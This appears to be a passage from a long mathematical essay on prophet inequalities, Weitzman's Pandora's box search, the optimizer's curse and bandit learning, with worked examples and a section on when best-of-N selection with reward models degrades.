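To find the curve, Feng and colleagues describe the unknown distribution by the average number of rewards that exceed each threshold. They derive a lower bound on the gambler's reward for every such description and choose a curve that makes the lowest of these bounds as high as they can. They then confirm, using a computation that controls rounding errors, that the bound is at least 0.7419 for all distributions. Even a straight line from the full expected maximum down to zero guarantees 0.6906. No smoothly falling threshold fixed in advance can guarantee more than 0.74197, so the forty-piece curve is almost the best of its kind. For options with different distributions in random order, a similar rule guarantees 0.6902, more than the previous record of 0.688, which was set by a rule that required full knowledge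 of the distributions.

**Learning the tail from early rewards.** These guarantees cover the worst distribution, but for a power law with alpha = 3, a gambler who knew the tail could get about 85%. Kim, Grebennikova and Perchet (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Learning for Parametric Prophet Inequalities*, show how to reach this limit without knowing alpha in advance. For Pareto rewards with a known minimum, the method has three steps:

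1. Reject the first m rewards and average the logarithms of their ratios to the minimum. This average estimates 1/alpha, so its inverse estimates alpha.
2. Raise the estimate of alpha slightly to allow for error. This makes the assumed tail lighter and the thresholds lower, so the gambler is less likely to hold out for rewards that never come.
3. Compute the best thresholds for this alpha by working backwards, and use them on the remaining rewards.

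If m grows faster than the square of ln n but more slowly than n, the gambler's share gets arbitrarily close to that of someone who knows alpha. The same approach works for exponential rewards and some bounded ones, but it requires independent rewards from a single distribution whose form is known except for one parameter. Kim and colleagues prove that, under a power law, no rule that uses only each reward's rank among those seen so far and ignores its size can reach the same limit.

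The result is about very long sequences. For Pareto rewards, Kim and colleagues suggest setting m to √(n ln(1/d)) × ln n, where d is the accepted chance that the estimate is too far off. With d = 5%, this means rejecting about 2% of a million rewards, 16% of ten thousand, and 80% of a hundred.

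## What is left of the gain when each look costs something?

Unlike the gambler, a searcher can still take any option they have inspected. Each look shows them the exact reward but costs c, and only this cost keeps them from the prophet's reward.

### Ordering all the looks at once

Suppose a searcher has an unlimited supply of identical, independent options and must decide in advance how many to inspect, at a cost of c per look. With n looks, the expected net reward is E[max of n] − cn. The nth look is worthwhile if it raises the expected maximum by at least c. That increase is mu/n for exponential rewards and E[max of n]/(alpha × n) for Pareto rewards, by the earlier argument about the gap between the best and the second-best.

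If each look costs c = 0.1 and the rewards are exponential with mean 2, the nth look adds 2/n to the expected maximum, so the 20th look exactly breaks even. Twenty looks give an expected maximum of 7.20 and cost 2, for a net value of 5.20.

Pareto rewards with alpha = 2 and a minimum of 1 also have mean 2, but they make many more looks worthwhile. The expected maximum of n rewards is about √(πn), so the searcher maximizes √(πn) − cn. The maximum is at n = π/(4c²), where the net value is π/(4c). With c = 0.1, these are about 78.5 looks and 7.85. The exact formula gives 78 looks and a net value of 7.88. A 79th look changes the net value very little.

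The tail also determines how much to spend. At the best n, a searcher spends mu in total if rewards are exponential, whatever a look costs. With Pareto rewards, the searcher spends 1/alpha of the expected maximum, which is half here. If the cost of a look falls from 0.1 to 0.01, total spending stays at 2 for the exponential but rises from about 7.8 to 78.5 for the Pareto. For rewards spread evenly between 0 and 4, it falls from 0.5 to 0.19, because a few looks come close to the upper limit.

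Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, applied this reasoning to companies that test several product designs and launch the most profitable. They assumed that profits follow extreme-value distributions, the family that describes rescaled maxima. The problem is then easy to solve because the best of n draws has the same kind of distribution as a single draw. With a power-law tail, for example, the expected maximum is exactly n^(1/alpha) times the mean. If alpha = 2, the mean is 2 and each test costs c = 0.1, a company should test 100 designs and can expect to net 10. They found that how cheaper tests affect profits, the number of designs tested and total spending depends on the shape of the tail and on the scale of profits relative to the cost of a test.

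### Looking one at a time

A searcher who sees each result before paying for the next look can stop as soon as they find something good enough. To find the right standard, suppose they already hold a reward z. One more look gains them E[(X − z)^+] on average and costs c. The two are equal at a single value of z, the option's index:

E[(X − index)^+] = c.

For the Pareto options the left-hand side is 1/index, so the index is 10. For the exponential options it is 2e^(−index/2), so the index is 2 ln 20, or 5.99.

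With unlimited identical options, the best plan is to continue until a reward exceeds the index, and the net value of this plan equals the index. Let q be the chance that a reward exceeds the index. The searcher needs 1/q looks on average, at an average total cost of c/q. The reward they take exceeds the index by E[(X − index)^+]/q on average, which is also c/q, so the excess cancels the cost.

| Rewards, all with mean 2 | Cost per look | Best fixed number of looks | Net value | Average number of looks, one at a time | Net value (index) |
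|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.83 | 4.5 | 3.11 |
| Uniform, 0 to 4 | 0.01 | 19 | 3.61 | 14 | 3.72 |
| Exponential | 0.1 | 20 | 5.20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 200 | 9.76 | 200 | 10.60 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 0.1 | 78 | 7.88 | 100 | 10 |
| Pareto, alpha = 2 | 0.01 | 7,854 | 78.5 | 10,000 | 100 |

For exponential rewards with mean 2, looking one at a time adds less than 0.85 to the net reward from the best fixed number of looks, however small the cost per look. For Pareto rewards, the advantage grows in proportion to the total. When the cost per look is small, taking the best fixed number of looks yields Gamma(2 − 1/alpha)^(alpha/(alpha − 1)) of the index. This share is 79% for alpha = 2 and falls towards 56% as alpha approaches 1.

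A fixed number of looks can do far worse than that if each look is barely worth its cost. Suppose each look costs 0.9 and each option pays 1,000 with probability 0.1%. Someone who looks at one option at a time and stops at the first prize nets 100 on average, but the best fixed number, 106 looks, nets only 5.2. The first look earns an average of 0.1 more than it costs, but once the chance that an earlier look in the batch has already found a prize exceeds 10%, adding another look loses money on average.

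Delay favors ordering all the looks at once. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) allows each look to take time. If waiting for a result multiplies the value of everything later by 0.99, the index of the Pareto options drops from 10 to 6.1. Ordering the looks together requires only one such wait and still nets about 7.7. When results are related, sequential tests have a further advantage because earlier results can guide later tests. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke modeled this trade-off in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (1999). Parallel testing is faster but needs more tests, because none of them can build on the others.

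Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, discusses an example by the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants one new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design. A good design costs another $50 million to complete, and a poor one costs another $100 million. The expected total cost is $90 million with one prototype and $88 million with two built at once, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design. Scherer points out that Nelson left out building prototypes one after another. With up to three in sequence, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, but completion takes 65.7 months on average, compared with 50.8 for two at once.

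Scherer found that working in batches, which mixes the two approaches, raises profits, but that most of the improvement comes from having two rounds instead of one. In an earlier calculation, he found the cheapest way to reach a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods, when each project succeeds with probability 5%, was to run batches of 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 projects. Starting with small batches saves money because an early success makes the later, larger batches unnecessary.

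### Weitzman's rule for different options

If the options differ, the searcher also has to choose an order. Weitzman called this Pandora's problem, with each option a closed box that has its own cost and its own distribution of rewards. He proved that a simple rule is optimal when the rewards are independent:

- Compute each box's index from its own cost and distribution, ignoring all the other boxes.
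- Open the boxes in order of index, highest first.
- Stop when the best reward so far exceeds the index of every closed box, and take that reward.

For a box that pays a prize V with probability p and otherwise nothing, the index is V − c/p. In the running example with c = 0.1, the box with a 10% chance of 10 has an index of 9, and the box with a sure 1 has an index of 0.9. The searcher should open the box with the 10% chance first, even though both boxes have mean 1.

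It can be best to open a box first even if it looks worse by most measures. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two processes but will use only one. The safe process costs 15 to develop and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. The risky one costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 20%, otherwise nothing. The safe process is cheaper to develop, has a much higher mean and never fails. Weitzman also made it faster to develop, but his conclusion holds without any delays, when the indices are 70 for the safe process and 140 for the risky one. Starting with the risky process then nets 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the safe one.

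The risky process is worth trying first because a success makes the safe one unnecessary, whereas a company that starts with the safe process will go on to try the risky one whatever it finds. Only rewards above the index can end the search, so the index does not depend on how the lower rewards are distributed. Spreading out the rewards without changing their mean can raise the index but never lower it.

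### Why the rule is optimal

Weitzman's own proof is by induction on the number of closed boxes. He showed that any plan that starts with a lower-index box improves if the searcher opens the highest-index box before it, which *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023), a survey, describes as a local improvement argument. Kleinberg and others found a shorter proof in 2016. Amanatidis, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time*, give its main step in algebra, and the same argument works with an imaginary backer:

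1. The backer pays for every look. In return, if the searcher takes a reward above its box's index, the backer keeps the part above the index.
2. By the definition of the index, the part above it averages exactly the cost of the look. The searcher decides to look before seeing the reward, so they cannot select looks that favor the backer. The backer breaks even if the searcher always takes a reward that exceeds its index, and otherwise loses money.
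3. With the backer, the searcher pays nothing and receives min(X_i, index of i) from the box they choose. This is at most the largest of these capped rewards. Since the backer never profits on average, the searcher cannot do better alone. No plan therefore nets more than E[max min(X_i, index of i)].
4. Weitzman's rule reaches this limit. It stops at once when a reward exceeds its own index, because no closed box has a higher one, so the backer breaks even.
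5. The rule also picks the largest capped reward. A closed box cannot have a larger one, because its index is no higher than the chosen reward or the chosen box's index. If the chosen reward is below its index, it is simply the largest reward seen. If it is above, the search only got as far as that box because all earlier rewards were no higher than its index.

Paying for looks therefore has exactly the same effect on the searcher's expected net reward as getting free looks at rewards capped at their indices. The earlier results about caps apply directly. For Pareto options with alpha = 2 and c = 0.1, the cap is 10:

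| Number of options | Expected maximum (free looks) | Net value when each look costs 0.1 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.68 | 4.69 | 73% |
| 100 | 17.7 | 9.12 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 56.1 | 10.0 | 15% |

The last column compares the searcher with the prophet and with an advance chooser, who gets 2. With ten options, the searcher rarely finds a reward above 10, so they usually inspect them all. With a thousand options, the expected maximum is far above the index, but most of that value is not worth the cost of searching for it.

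### Taking an option without looking

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its reward, but many real searchers can take a reward without inspecting it first. A student, for example, can accept a place at a university they have never visited. In the running example, a searcher who follows the rule nets 1.71 on average, because after a failed long shot they pay 0.1 to open a box they know contains 1. If they can take that box unopened, they net 1.8.

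Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, showed that being allowed to take a box unopened can change both the best order for opening boxes and when to stop. For example, suppose box A pays 10 or 0 with equal probability and costs 1.5 to open, while box B pays 7 or 0 with equal probability and costs 0.5. Their indices are 7 and 6, so Weitzman's rule is to open A first. Opening A and falling back on B unopened nets 5.25 on average, while opening B and falling back on A unopened nets 5.5. A is the better box to take unopened because it has the higher mean and costs more to open.

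### A fixed number of looks

Sometimes the number of looks is limited, as when a committee has time for only ten interviews. Suppose a searcher can inspect m of n different options for free and can take only an option they have inspected. Weitzman noted that his rule does not solve this problem. If the company in his example can develop only one process, it should choose the safe one, which nets 62.5, compared with 28 for the risky one.

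Choosing the m options with the highest means can be a serious mistake. *Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) describes a manager who picks ten people from twenty for a team whose score is that of its best member. Ten candidates always score 1.1, and each of the other ten scores 10 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. The reliable candidates have higher averages, but a team of them scores only 1.1, while a team of the others averages 6.51.

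The value of an option depends on which others are in the set, so ranking the options by some better score does not solve the problem in general. Suppose one option gives a certain reward of 1.1 and two others have exponential rewards with mean 1. The certain option is the best single choice, but the best pair leaves it out, because the two exponential options have an expected maximum of 1.5, compared with 1.43 for the certain option and one exponential option. Mehta and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and Raghu that no rule that scores each option separately can guarantee more than 8/9 of the best expected maximum.

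Mehta and colleagues also prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only like a power of n. Trying all sets quickly becomes impossible, since there are already 17 trillion ways to choose ten options from a hundred. Getting close to the best set is much easier. For any fixed margin of error, they give a fast method that works roughly as follows:

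1. Merge all very large rewards of an option into one prize with the same average, and ignore very small rewards.
2. Round the remaining rewards and their contributions to the mean, so that every option belongs to one of a limited number of types.
3. Decide how many options of each type to include by trying the possible combinations. Within a type, take the options with the highest means.

### How much a fixed set loses

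A searcher who chooses each look after seeing the previous results can do better than any fixed set. Suppose they have two looks and three options: a sure 3, an even chance of 6 or nothing, and a 10% chance of 20. They should start with the even chance. If it gives 6, the sure 3 is useless and they should try for the 20. If it fails, they should take the sure 3. This plan averages 5.2, compared with 4.7 for the best fixed pair.

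The loss from fixing the set is never very large. If the only restriction is a limit of m looks, some fixed set gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best adaptive plan gets. The proof reuses the argument for the correlation gap:

1. Let x_i be the probability that the adaptive plan inspects option i. These probabilities add up to m if the plan uses all its looks. Since the searcher decides to look before seeing the reward, the chance that they inspect option i and find more than t is x_i × P(X_i > t).
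2. Now inspect each option independently with probability x_i. Each option keeps the same chance of being inspected and exceeding t, so by the correlation-gap bound the expected maximum is at least 63% of the adaptive plan's.
3. This random set has m options only on average. Take any two options whose probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, and move probability from one to the other. Because the two partly duplicate each other, the expected maximum is a convex function of the amount moved, so a move in at least one direction does not lower it. Repeat until m of the probabilities are 1 and the rest are 0.

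A fixed plan can lose more of the adaptive value under more complicated restrictions, such as when looks have different prices and a common budget, or when one look is possible only after another. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, proved that a fixed plan still gets at least half of the adaptive value if the searcher may always stop early. They show that a good fixed plan exists by running the adaptive plan on imaginary rewards drawn from the same distributions, then inspecting the same options in reality. Half is the best possible guarantee for monotone submodular functions in general, a class that includes the expected maximum.

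These guarantees apply when the searcher can take one option, or a set whose value is submodular. If the searcher can take several options but only in certain combinations, fixing the looks in advance can lose much more of the value. Rubinstein and Singla (2026), in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, constructed cases where an adaptive plan gets roughly (log n)² times as much as any fixed one. The adaptive plan inspects the most valuable options first and uses the results to decide which of the smaller ones still matter.

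### Options that need several trials

A single look often gives the searcher only partial information about an option. A drug works for some patients and not for others, so testing it on one patient gives little information about how often it works. In *Sequential Design of Experiments via Linear Programming*, Guha and Munagala (2008) studied a searcher who has a limited number of trials and may try each option several times. The searcher then chooses the option with the highest posterior mean, which is its expected reward given the results. They proved that a plan that fixes the number of trials of each option in advance can do worse than an adaptive plan by a factor of order √n.

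Their example has n options of three kinds, and a budget of 5n trials. With n = 10,000, the numbers are roughly these:

- About 9,900 options are worthless and always pay 0.
- About 99 options always pay the same tiny amount.
- On average one option is good. It pays 1 with probability 1% and otherwise the same tiny amount.

The adaptive plan tries every option once and drops those that pay 0. This uses 10,000 of the 50,000 trials and leaves about 100 options, so the searcher can test each of them at least 200 times. If there is a good option, it has an 87% chance of paying 1 at least once in 200 trials, and the searcher then knows which one it is.

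A fixed plan can't drop the worthless options after one trial, so it wastes almost all of its trials on them. Five trials per option identify the good one only 5% of the time. Otherwise it looks the same as the 99 options that pay the tiny amount, and the searcher has to guess. Overall, the searcher chooses the good option about 6% of the time. Testing fewer options more often does not help, because the good one is then probably not among them. A larger budget helps only slowly. If the fixed plan gets g times as many trials, the adaptive plan can still be better by a factor of order √(n/g).

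The adaptive plan doesn't need to move back and forth between options. It can test them one by one, drop each at its first 0, and otherwise continue for up to 200 trials. More generally, Guha and Munagala prove that for any set of independent options, some plan that goes through them in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one gets at least a quarter of the best adaptive value, and that a computer can find such a plan efficiently. Most of the loss in the example therefore comes from being unable to stop testing an option when its early results are bad.

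If one trial fully reveals an option's reward, a searcher gains nothing by stopping early on that option. Guha and Munagala show that trying a fixed set of options then achieves at least a seventh of the adaptive value under a budget, even when trials have different costs and the searcher may take an option they never tried.

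## What is left of the gain when a look can mislead?

Weitzman's searcher learns the exact reward in a box by opening it, but most real tests, such as job interviews, are only a rough guide to the reward. Suppose the decision-maker tests every option once before choosing, and ignore the cost of testing. Each option i gives a result Z_i. If the decision-maker knows how likely each result is for each possible reward, they can calculate each option's posterior mean, W_i = E[X_i | Z_i], and choose the option with the highest.

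No other rule does better on average. Given the results, any option is worth its posterior mean, and none is worth more than the largest posterior mean. Assaf, Goldstein and Samuel-Cahn (2001), in *A Statistical Version of Prophet Inequalities*, use this argument to show that the most anyone can attain is E[max W_i], the expected maximum of the posterior means. It lies between the two quantities defined at the start:

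max E[X_i] ≤ E[max W_i] ≤ E[max X_i].

1. Averaged over all possible results, an option's posterior mean equals its original mean E[X_i]. E[max W_i] is therefore at least mu, for the same reason that R is never below 1.
2. For any given results, W_i is the average of X_i over the cases that remain possible. In each of those cases max X_i is at least X_i, so every W_i, including the largest, is at most the average of max X_i given the results. Averaging over the results gives the second inequality.

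The first inequality is an equality if no result can make another option strictly better than the advance chooser's pick. The second is an equality if the results always identify a best option, even if they leave its exact reward unknown. By the second inequality, the gain from testing, E[max W_i] − mu, is at most the expected value of perfect information. If the tests are independent too, the posterior means are independent nonnegative variables with the same means as the rewards, so the earlier bounds on R also apply to them.

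### False positives among long shots

Suppose each of ten long shots pays 100 with probability p = 0.01 and nothing otherwise. A test passes every winner and a share f of the losers, so an option passes with probability q = p + (1 − p)f. An option that fails is worthless. One that passes is a winner with probability p/q, so its posterior mean is 100p/q = 1/q. The test in effect turns each long shot into a milder one that pays 1/q with probability q, and the ratio of E[max W_i] to mu is (1 − (1 − q)^10)/q.

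| Share of losers that pass, f | Chance that an option passes, q | Posterior mean after passing | Ratio for ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 9.56 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 50.3 | 9.15 |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 9.2 | 6.28 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 1.98 | 1.98 |

At f = 0.01, half of the options that pass are losers, but the ratio hardly falls, because a false positive does harm only when a real winner also passes, and two of the ten options seldom pass together. At f = 0.1, about one option passes on average even if there is no winner, so when there is a winner, a loser that looks just as good often passes too.

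Passing a test with false-positive rate f can never make an option worth more than 1/f times its original mean, however large the prize. If f is 1%, an option with a one-in-a-million chance of paying a million is worth just under 100 after it passes. This limit matters most when there are enough options for a winner to be likely. A false-positive rate of 1% lowers the ratio from 63 to 44 with a hundred long shots and p = 0.01, and from 632 to 91 with a thousand long shots and p = 0.001. Keeping most of the gain in such cases requires f to be small compared with p.

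Missing winners is less harmful than passing losers. For the ten long shots, a test that never passes a loser but misses half of the winners gives a ratio of 5.37, compared with 1.98 for a test that finds every winner but passes half of the losers. Retesting the options that pass can remove many false positives with few extra tests. At f = 0.1, only 1.09 of the ten options pass on average, and testing those again lowers f to 0.01 and raises the ratio from 6.28 to 9.15. This works only if the second test's errors are independent of the first's.

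### The optimizer's curse

Many people skip the posterior means, choose the option with the highest raw estimate, and take that estimate at face value. Suppose each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero whatever the true reward is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the highest estimate still overstates its option's value on average, because picking the highest favors options with positive errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. On average, the estimate for the best option equals that option's true value, which is at least the true value of the chosen option.

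The first half of the proof also shows that the expected maximum of the raw estimates is at least E[max X_i]. A ratio computed from raw estimates therefore overestimates R, which is already more than the decision-maker can attain. For example, if ten options are all worth the same, R is 1, but the highest estimate averages 1.31 times their common value when the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of a fifth of that value.

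With options of equal value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error for three options and 1.54 for ten. It is smaller if the true values differ. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first gave 0.22, but their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised it to 0.54 after they found an error in their simulation. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two definitions that match these figures. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option by 0.22 and the value of the chosen option by 0.54. The difference of 0.32 is the average loss from picking the wrong option, which happens 27% of the time.

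The curse is weaker when the options share errors. If all the estimates for developing an oil field rely on the same guess about how much oil is there, a wrong guess raises or lowers them together without favoring any one of them.

### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior distribution of true values and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. That mean is the option's average reward given the results, so on average the actual reward does not fall short of it.

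In the normal case the correction is simple. Suppose the rewards are normal with mean mu and standard deviation s, and the errors are normal with standard deviation e. An estimate V then gives the posterior mean

W = mu + b(V − mu), where b = s²/(s² + e²).

For example, let mu = 10, s = 3 and e = 4. (A reward is then negative only about once in 2,300 draws.) The factor b is 0.36, so the correction removes 64% of an estimate's distance from the mean. With ten options:

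| Average of the largest | Formula | Value | Divided by mu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | mu + 1.54 √(s² + e²) | 17.7 | 1.77 |
| True reward | mu + 1.54 s | 14.6 | 1.46 |
| Posterior mean | mu + 1.54 s²/√(s² + e²) | 12.8 | 1.28 |

The test closes 60% of the gap between the advance chooser and the prophet. When the rewards and errors are normally distributed, this share equals the correlation between the estimates and the rewards, s/√(s² + e²), for any number of options.

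If all errors have the same standard deviation, this correction changes what the decision-maker should expect but not which option they should choose. If some tests are more precise than others, it can change the choice too. For example, an option with an estimate of 18 and e = 4 has a posterior mean of 12.9, while one with an estimate of 15 and e = 1 has a posterior mean of 14.5, so the second is better.

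Ben-Haim objects that the prior has to come from somewhere. A company that has run thousands of similar experiments can estimate it from their results, and *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to do so. One of them, Tweedie's formula, does not require working out the prior. For normal errors of equal size, the posterior mean is the estimate plus e² times the slope of the logarithm of the density of all estimates. High estimates usually lie where this density is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers them. A one-off decision has no such record, so the quality of the correction depends on the decision-maker's judgment about the prior.

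### Heavy tails in the rewards

The normal formula removes the same share of every estimate's distance from the mean. This is wrong if the rewards are heavy-tailed, because an extreme estimate is then more likely to reflect an extreme reward than an extreme error. Azevedo and colleagues illustrate this with data from Microsoft's search engine Bing, where the effects of changes have a very heavy tail. Their figures imply that estimated improvements of 0.054% and 0.081% have posterior means of 0.010% and 0.050%. A normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance would give 0.021% and 0.031%, which is too high for the mediocre result and too low for the outstanding one.

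*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) compares how much three priors correct an estimate as it moves away from the mean. With a normal prior, the correction grows without limit. With a double exponential prior, it levels off. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the correction grows at first but eventually shrinks, leaving the estimate almost unchanged.

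Heavy-tailed rewards therefore make rough tests more useful. If the errors average zero and are independent of the rewards, someone who takes the option with the highest raw estimate loses, on average, at most the expected maximum of the errors, because an option can have a higher estimate than the best one only if its error is larger by at least the difference between their rewards. With 10,000 Pareto rewards with alpha = 2 and mean 2, and normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, the expected maximum reward is 177 and the expected loss is at most 7.7, so the test preserves at least 95% of the maximum. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarizes a 2020 model by Azevedo and others in which a company should divide its users equally among many small tests if the quality of its ideas is sufficiently heavy-tailed. If the tail is light and there are few users, it should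 put them all into one test.

### Heavy tails in the errors

If errors have a heavier tail than rewards, an extreme estimate mostly reflects an extreme error. Suppose a reward is 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, and the estimate is the reward plus an independent error. An estimate of 10 means either a reward of 1 and an error of 9, or a reward of 0 and an error of 10. How much this estimate raises the chance that the reward is 1 depends on how much more likely an error of 9 is than an error of 10. The table compares normal errors (standard deviation 1), Laplace errors (density proportional to e^(−|x|)), and Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom (a power-law tail with alpha = 3).

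| Score | Chance that the reward is 1, normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 23% | 10.4% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that the expected reward at extreme scores can follow only three patterns when rewards are bounded, errors are independent of rewards, and the logarithm of the error density falls at a rate that approaches a limit, which may be infinite. If the limit is infinite, as for normal errors, the expected reward approaches the highest possible reward. If the limit is a positive constant, the expected reward levels off between the average and the highest. If the limit is zero, as for Student-t, Pareto and lognormal errors, the expected reward returns to the average, so taking the highest-scoring of a very large number of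 options does no better than picking at random.

This failure comes from the rule of picking the highest score rather than from the information in the scores. Adding options can never lower E[max W_i], because the decision-maker can ignore them. With the Student-t errors above, a score of about 2.3 is the most promising, with a 26% chance of a reward. Given enough options, someone who picks a score near 2.3 gets 2.6 times the average reward, while someone who picks the highest score gets close to the average.

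*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about rewards without an upper limit. If the error is independent of the reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the reward, the expected reward given a score above t returns to the average reward as t grows. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the expected reward grows without limit. For power laws, "sufficiently heavier" means the reward's alpha exceeds the error's by more than 1. With alpha = 2.5 for the reward and 2 for the error, most extreme scores come from errors, but the few that come from rewards are so large that the expected reward still grows.

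### Best-of-N selection

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. Gui and colleagues show that the scores affect the result only through how they rank the answers. The average quality of the chosen answer is a weighted average of the quality at each rank, with more weight on the top ranks as N grows. Quality can therefore decline with N only if higher-scoring answers are worse on average somewhere in the ranking.

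Simulations tested the theorem with N up to 512. With normal errors, quality never fell as N grew, and with Laplace errors it showed no clear decline. With Student-t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality peaked and then fell at all six tested levels of correlation between score and quality. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall, so a rising curve does not prove that a larger N is safe.

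Declines were rare with real reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five public tasks with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a programming task, the eighth of answers that the model ranked highest was worse than the average answer. One reward model did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by N = 32. Three others did 8 to 17 points worse than picking an answer at random.

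Heavy-tailed errors alone do not explain these failures. If errors are independent of quality and their density falls steadily in the tail, extreme scores can bring expected quality back to the average but not below it. The scores of correct and incorrect programs must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because those of incorrect programs varied more. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but its variance depends on quality, the highest scores eventually come from the quality level with the largest variance, even if that level is the lowest.

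Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this happens for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and the wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation. Selection helps at first because of the difference in means, but accuracy eventually falls to zero because of the difference in spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

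N = exp(D²/(2d²)),

where D is the difference between the means and d is the difference between the standard deviations. If D = 1, this is about 7 answers for d = 0.5 and about 3,000 for d = 0.25. The formula is rough, because it ignores how many answers are right, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to a small difference in spread.

### The gambler with noisy observations

A gambler who sees only noisy results can treat the posterior means W_i as the rewards. Assaf and colleagues prove that every prophet inequality for independent rewards still holds if the prophet sees the same noisy results. The gambler can get more than half of E[max W_i] by accepting the first reward whose posterior mean reaches a fixed threshold. The better guarantees for identical distributions also hold, and the prophet's advantage over the gambler is still at most a quarter of the range.

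The gambler has no such guarantee against a prophet who sees the true rewards. *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations* (Kim and Perchet, 2026) gives an example with n options that each pay 1 with probability 1/n and otherwise pay nothing, observed with normal errors of fixed standard deviation. For large n, the prophet's expected reward is about 0.63, but the gambler's tends to 0 even if the gambler knows the distributions. With a million options and a standard deviation of 1, the highest result is typically about 4.9. That result is about 81 times as likely from a winner as from a loser, but only about one option in a million is a winner, so the option that produced it has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being one. Seeing all the results before choosing would not help the gambler much. Normal errors are harmless in the theorem by Gui and colleagues because the distribution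 of rewards stays fixed as n grows, whereas here winners become rarer.

Kim and Perchet restore a guarantee by assuming that each reward is a weighted sum of features the gambler can see, such as a job applicant's qualifications. The weights are unknown but the same for all options. The gambler uses a small share of the options to estimate the weights, then accepts the first later option whose reward is high even on a cautious estimate. As the estimates improve, the errors in individual results stop mattering. For identically distributed options, the gambler gets at least 63% of the true expected maximum as n grows, provided this maximum does not shrink too fast. In simulations with 100,000 options, the gambler used about 2,150 to estimate the weights and exceeded this share.

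If the distributions differ, the best rewards may come while the gambler is still learning. Kim and Perchet show that with d features, the gambler's share of the expected maximum can then be as low as 1/d, even without noise. They can guarantee the gambler half of the expected maximum of the rewards that come after the learning phase, or half of the full expected maximum if the gambler may go back once to the options used for learning.

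## Why is the expected maximum the benchmark for learning which option is best?

A single noisy test of each option is sometimes not enough to obtain even half of the expected maximum, as in Kim and Perchet's example with normal errors. Using the options repeatedly helps, because each use is another test and the errors average out. Here X_i is the fixed but unknown average reward per use of option i, and individual rewards vary around it. Computer scientists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but may pay differently. In each of T rounds, the learner uses one option and sees only that option's reward.

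Someone who knew every option's quality would always use the best one and earn E[max X_i] per round on average. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) defines Bayesian regret as the learner's expected shortfall from this benchmark. Over T rounds, it equals T × E[max X_i] minus the learner's expected total reward.

This is a sensible standard because a learner can come as close to it as they like, given enough rounds. Suppose two options have rewards between 0 and 1 and their expected rewards differ by D. A simple method uses both equally often until their average results differ by more than chance can explain, then keeps the better one. The error in an average of m results shrinks like 1/√m, so this takes roughly 1/D² rounds. Each use of the worse option loses D on average, for a total loss of about 1/D. If D is below 1/√T, the learner may never tell the options apart, but the loss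 over all T rounds is then at most T × D, which is less than √T. Regret therefore grows no faster than √T, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Slivkins notes that no method does better in the worst case. With n options, the best methods have regret of order √(nT), so the average shortfall per round shrinks like √(n/T).

### What exploration can add at most

A greedy learner always takes the option with the highest posterior mean. It learns from the options it uses, but it never explores, meaning it never accepts a lower expected reward now to learn something for later. It still averages at least mu per round, because the highest posterior mean is at least mu on average.

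No learner can average more than E[max X_i] = R × mu, so exploration can multiply a greedy learner's reward by at most R.

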